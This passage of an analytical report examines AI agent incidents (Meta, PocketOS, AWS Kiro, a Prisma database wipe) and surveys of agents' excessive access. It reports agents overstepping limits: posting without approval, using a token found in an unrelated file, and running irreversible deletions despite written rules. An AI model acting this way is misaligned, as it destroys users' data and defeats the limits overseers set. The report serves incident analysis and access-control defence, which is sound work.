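The main dispute is whether the agent "went rogue". Mann reports that it acted without approval. Meta's spokesperson, quoted by Futurism, said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident with other checks. These accounts are compatible, since the agent posted a message without permission but didn't touch the data or its access settings. The head of an AI safety company points out in ITPro's *Meta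 engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access because a person trusted it.

### PocketOS and a token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The founder, Crane, described the deletion a little over 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the hosting company, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab.

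The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single deletion request, which removed the production database in nine seconds.

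When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and hadn't checked. A model's explanation after the fact isn't a reliable record of why it acted, but confusion between staging and production is consistent with the other details of the incident. Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but it ran the deletion anyway.

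Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. Railway's ordinary backups disappeared along with the database, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental businesses that couldn't find their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database from its own systems. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

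Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says every token has full authority. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. The narrower tokens might not have helped, because they limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that permits only changes to domains. If the domains belonged to the production service, as seems likely, a token limited to production could probably still have deleted the production volume.

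Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but its API deleted them immediately. Another customer besides PocketOS was surprised by a permanent deletion that month. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the window now covers API deletions too.

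### Kiro and the outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one of AWS's regions in mainland China. The outage lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page, which summarizes two conflicting accounts of the cause.

The first comes from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the incident. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon blames user error, saying someone had misconfigured a role and any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

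Amazon doesn't say in its statement what the engineers asked Kiro to do or what it did. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro's mistake was treating deletion as an acceptable repair for a live service. A report collected by the AI Incident Database says the engineers had broader permissions than expected and nobody had to review the agent's changes. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it wasn't mandatory before.

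According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an AWS spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default. If Kiro did delete the environment, someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion, and Amazon hasn't said which.

The damage seems to have been small. Cost Explorer reports on spending and doesn't run customers' programs, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon hasn't described how it restored the service, and it denies the newspaper's claim that a second outage affected AWS.

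Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer "user error" to "AI" as the cause. Some outside experts make a similar distinction. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the head of Keeper Security, which sells access controls, calls the PocketOS deletion an access control failure, not a hallucination problem. But the deletion required both a mistake by the agent and a token that allowed it to delete the database.

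### A live database in place of a disposable one

The most recent of the four incidents has the weakest sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July 2026 and relies on a developer's Reddit post and two later articles. The developer had asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to repair the structure of a database for a personal project, and had given it access to the live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent ran a planning command from Prisma, a database management tool, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

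*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma's maker, explains how a planning command can erase a live database. Before version 8, Prisma planned a change by replaying the database's whole history of changes in a second, disposable "shadow" database. It erased the shadow database without asking at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma erased the live database.

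Madden's account confirms that the tool behaves this way, and Prisma's documentation warns against giving both databases the same address. The account doesn't independently confirm the incident, because it links to social media posts rather than a log of the session. Madden also uses the incident to promote Prisma 8, which plans changes without connecting to a database. Still, nobody seems to dispute the basic story, and the mechanism makes it credible.

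This deletion is the closest to a read-only mistake. The command, "migrate diff", is meant to find the differences between two versions of a database's structure, so an engineer who approved commands by name could easily have let it run.

### Which limits would have helped

The answers below are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has repeated the incidents with the limits in place. The Kiro row assumes that the Financial Times is right about the deletion.

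| Incident | Read-only role for the agent | Narrower scope | Deletion delay | Check by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Only if the agent couldn't reach the other token | Yes, if the token covered only staging or only domains | Would have made the deletion reversible | Probably, if Railway had asked for approval outside the agent |
| Kiro | Yes | Yes, if Kiro had no production access | Might have shortened the outage | Probably |
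| Meta | No | Only a narrower role for the engineer | No | Probably, if someone tested the advice or reviewed the access change |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, if the database enforced it | Yes, if the agent had only a test database | No, if it covered only deletion of the whole database | Only if the reviewer recognized the address |

In the PocketOS incident, an agent got around its limits by using a credential it found in a file. A read-only role would not have helped if the token had stayed in that file.

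Read-only access would also have stopped some of these agents from doing their jobs. The developer wanted Claude Opus 5 to repair a database, which requires write access. A company could give such an agent write access to a copy and let a person apply the result to production. An agent that only diagnoses problems can work with read-only access.

A deletion delay protects only against deletions made through the system that has the delay. Railway's delay covers volumes, so if an agent logged in to a database on Railway and dropped its tables, the volume would still exist, the delay wouldn't start, and the company would need a backup. A delay also doesn't keep a service running, so PocketOS's customers would still have lost access to their bookings until someone noticed and undid the deletion.

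At Meta, a check would have been most useful after the agent gave its advice and before the engineer changed the access settings. A second engineer could have reviewed the new settings, or the first could have tried them on data that wasn't sensitive. Requiring the colleague who had asked the agent to approve its answer before the agent posted it might have helped less, because that colleague might not have known the answer either.

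All four incidents became public because something visible went wrong. When a read-only agent searches the wrong field and reports no errors, the outage may last longer, and the engineers may never learn why. The lack of well-known incidents involving read-only agents is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless.

### Cyera's collection of cases

A large collection of cases depends less on a few famous ones, although it still contains only what people report. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes the largest collection with a published breakdown by type of harm. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security software company Cyera, gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They cleaned and sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus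 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand.

This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker. Elsewhere in the article, Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 as cases that directly involved corporate production environments, which is a different criterion. Some of their examples fit neither description well, such as a user's report that a coding agent had deleted much of a personal computer's hard drive.

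The last column of the table is an estimate from the descriptions of the categories, not a finding by Halamish and Tokarev.

| Category | Cases | Would a read-only role have helped? |
|---|---:|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails or gained privileges | 59 | In some cases |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | Rarely |
| Deleted data, code or cloud resources | 65 | Yes, if the agent had no other credentials |
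| Disrupted a service or physical system | 30 | Often |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 | With unwanted trades, but not with runaway queries |
| Corrupted records or false reports | 23 | With corrupted records, but not with false reports |

The categories add up to 218, not 188, so some cases probably belong to more than one. The article also gives the number of exposures as 18 in one place and 22 in another.

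Permissions mattered in more cases than the 59 in the first row. Halamish and Tokarev discuss PocketOS under deletions and Kiro under disrupted services, although excessive access was central to both. A better estimate would include the 65 deletions, because an agent can't delete anything without permission. If each of the 188 cases has at least one category, no more than 30 can appear in both rows, so between 94 and 124 cases (50% to 66%) involve either access control or deletion. This range still leaves out some disruptions in which permissions mattered.

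Halamish and Tokarev don't count the cases in which an agent only read data, and the number can't be worked out from the categories. The exposures include a reading mistake, in which an agent read secret keys from a developer's files and displayed them, but also a customer service chatbot whose records were in a publicly accessible database, which wasn't an agent's mistake. Reading can also waste money. In one case, a loop that was supposed to add information to a company's data made 2.3 million requests in a weekend.

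That loop led to a bill of $47,000, and Halamish and Tokarev list two other incidents with bills of exactly the same amount. The three may be separate events or retellings of one story that the sorting failed to merge.

The two famous cases provide a further check on the collection's accuracy. The article, published on 28 May, says PocketOS permanently lost some of its recent data, although Railway had already reported a full recovery. It also presents the Financial Times account of Kiro without Amazon's denial. Two cases are too few to judge the other 186, but they suggest that Halamish and Tokarev didn't always follow a story beyond its first reports.

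Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and many more from December onwards, a sharp rise they attribute to the spread of coding agents. They don't know how many agents were in use, so they can't say whether each agent became more or less likely to cause harm. People may also have become more willing to report such incidents after the first ones attracted attention.

### Surveys of agents that exceed their access

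Surveys can reveal incidents that companies never publish. According to ITPro, 39% of respondents to a survey by the identity security company SailPoint said that agents had accessed unauthorized systems, 33% that agents had accessed inappropriate data, and 32% that agents had downloaded such data. ITPro doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions.

An agent normally needs a credential to reach a system, so "unauthorized" in the survey probably means that the company didn't intend the access, rather than that the agent bypassed a technical barrier. If so, the 39% measures how often a company's permissions differ from what it intended. The figure for inappropriate data comes closest in these surveys to measuring harm from reading, but it doesn't distinguish an agent's mistake from a badly designed task.

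The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published two relevant surveys. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the first. In that survey, 53% of organizations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% said they had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Claw Times, a small news site, reports that Zenity helped write the questions and that the association's staff analysed the answers.

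In the second survey, commissioned by the identity company Token Security, 65% of organizations reported at least one incident that agents had caused in the past 12 months. Data exposure was the most common consequence, at 61%, but it accounted for at most 22 of the 188 cases in Halamish and Tokarev's collection. They suspect that companies often keep exposures quiet, which could explain the difference, but the survey may also have defined exposure more loosely.

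| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Share reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | Not given in the Claw Times report | 65% |
| Teleport (2026) | Teleport | 205 infrastructure and security leaders | 59% |

The three incident rates aren't comparable. Teleport, which sells access controls for infrastructure, counted respondents who "strongly suspect" an incident along with those who had experienced one. All the sponsors sell products that address the problem they asked about. This may influence the questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

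### Incident rates by level of access

Teleport's survey is the most relevant to least privilege, because it compares companies that give their AI systems different levels of access. Of the companies whose AI systems had excessive permissions, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the permissions its task required. Teleport concludes that the access is unsafe, rather than the AI.

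Eleven Market Research ran the survey for Teleport in December 2025 at organizations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that the respondents were in the United States and that "AI in infrastructure" included compliance automation and communication between machines, as well as agents. The incidents therefore did not necessarily involve an agent or a wrong query.

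The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the two groups make up the whole sample, the overall rate of 59% implies about 145 companies with excessive access and 60 without. Even with only 60 companies, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 10% to 28%, far below 76%.

But the groups could differ in other ways. If every agent has a 3% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions, a company with 50 agents has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of at least one incident, while a company with four has an 11% chance. Companies with many agents might also tend to grant broad access, perhaps because writing a narrow role for each agent takes too long.

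| | 100 companies with broad access | 100 companies with narrow access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Companies with 50 agents | 90 | 10 |
| Companies with four agents | 10 | 90 |
| Expected companies with an incident | 72 | 18 |

The companies with broad access have four times as many incidents, although access has no effect in this example. If a researcher compared only companies with 50 agents, the rate would be 78% in both groups. Company size could produce the same pattern, because large companies probably have more agents and might also have less orderly permissions.

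With two types of company, as in this example, heavy agent use would have to be at least 4.5 times as common among companies with broad access to explain Teleport's whole gap. A difference that large is possible but not especially likely, so agent use probably explains only part of the gap. Teleport says that access was a better predictor of incidents than the sophistication of a company's AI or the maturity of the organization. It doesn't say in its press release whether it compared companies of the same size or with the same number of agents.

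Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports incidents at 72% of companies that were confident in their AI deployments and at 33% of the others. Confidence could make a company careless, but confident companies may also use more AI and so have more chances for something to go wrong.

An incident can also change survey answers. A security leader who has investigated one has probably found permissions that the AI didn't need, while a leader who has never had an incident may assume that the permissions are tight. The survey would then show a link between excess permissions and incidents even if their companies' AIs had the same permissions. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure permissions from the cloud provider's records before any incident, then count incidents over the following year.

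### How much access goes unused

Excess access seems common. In the same Teleport survey, 70% of organizations said they gave AI more access than a person would get for the same task, including 19% that gave it significantly more. These are respondents' own judgements, though, and they don't show how much of the access the AI used.

Cyera reports that 96% of enterprise permissions go unused. Its analysis covers business applications such as Salesforce, so the figure may not apply to cloud roles. In some of the environments it analysed, nearly 30% of users had administrator rights, compared with a recommended 2% to 5%. The analysis that Parkinson and colleagues cite, in which 99% of permissions went unused, is more relevant because it covers cloud identities.

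According to a 2025 article from the Cloud Security Alliance, 31% of organizations that had suffered a cloud-related breach named excessive permissions as a cause. That figure includes attacks as well as mistakes. It also lacks a comparison with organizations that had no breach, many of which presumably have excessive permissions too.

The share of unused permissions is a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do, because it counts every permission equally. Suppose the checkout agent's role has 1,000 permissions and the agent uses 20 of them, so 98% go unused. Removing 900 permissions to list obscure resources would lower the unused share to 80%, but the agent could still read every customer's address. Removing only the permission to read orders would barely change the share, yet it would prevent the agent from disclosing those addresses. The share can also rise even if the agent's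 behaviour doesn't change, as when AWS adds permissions to the managed policy for its operations agent.

Some unused permissions are also worth keeping. An agent that investigates outages may need to read the orders database's settings only once a year, so a rule that removes every permission unused in the past 90 days would probably remove that one. It would be safer to first remove the unused permissions that expose personal data or allow changes, then test the reduced role on past incidents before removing the rest.
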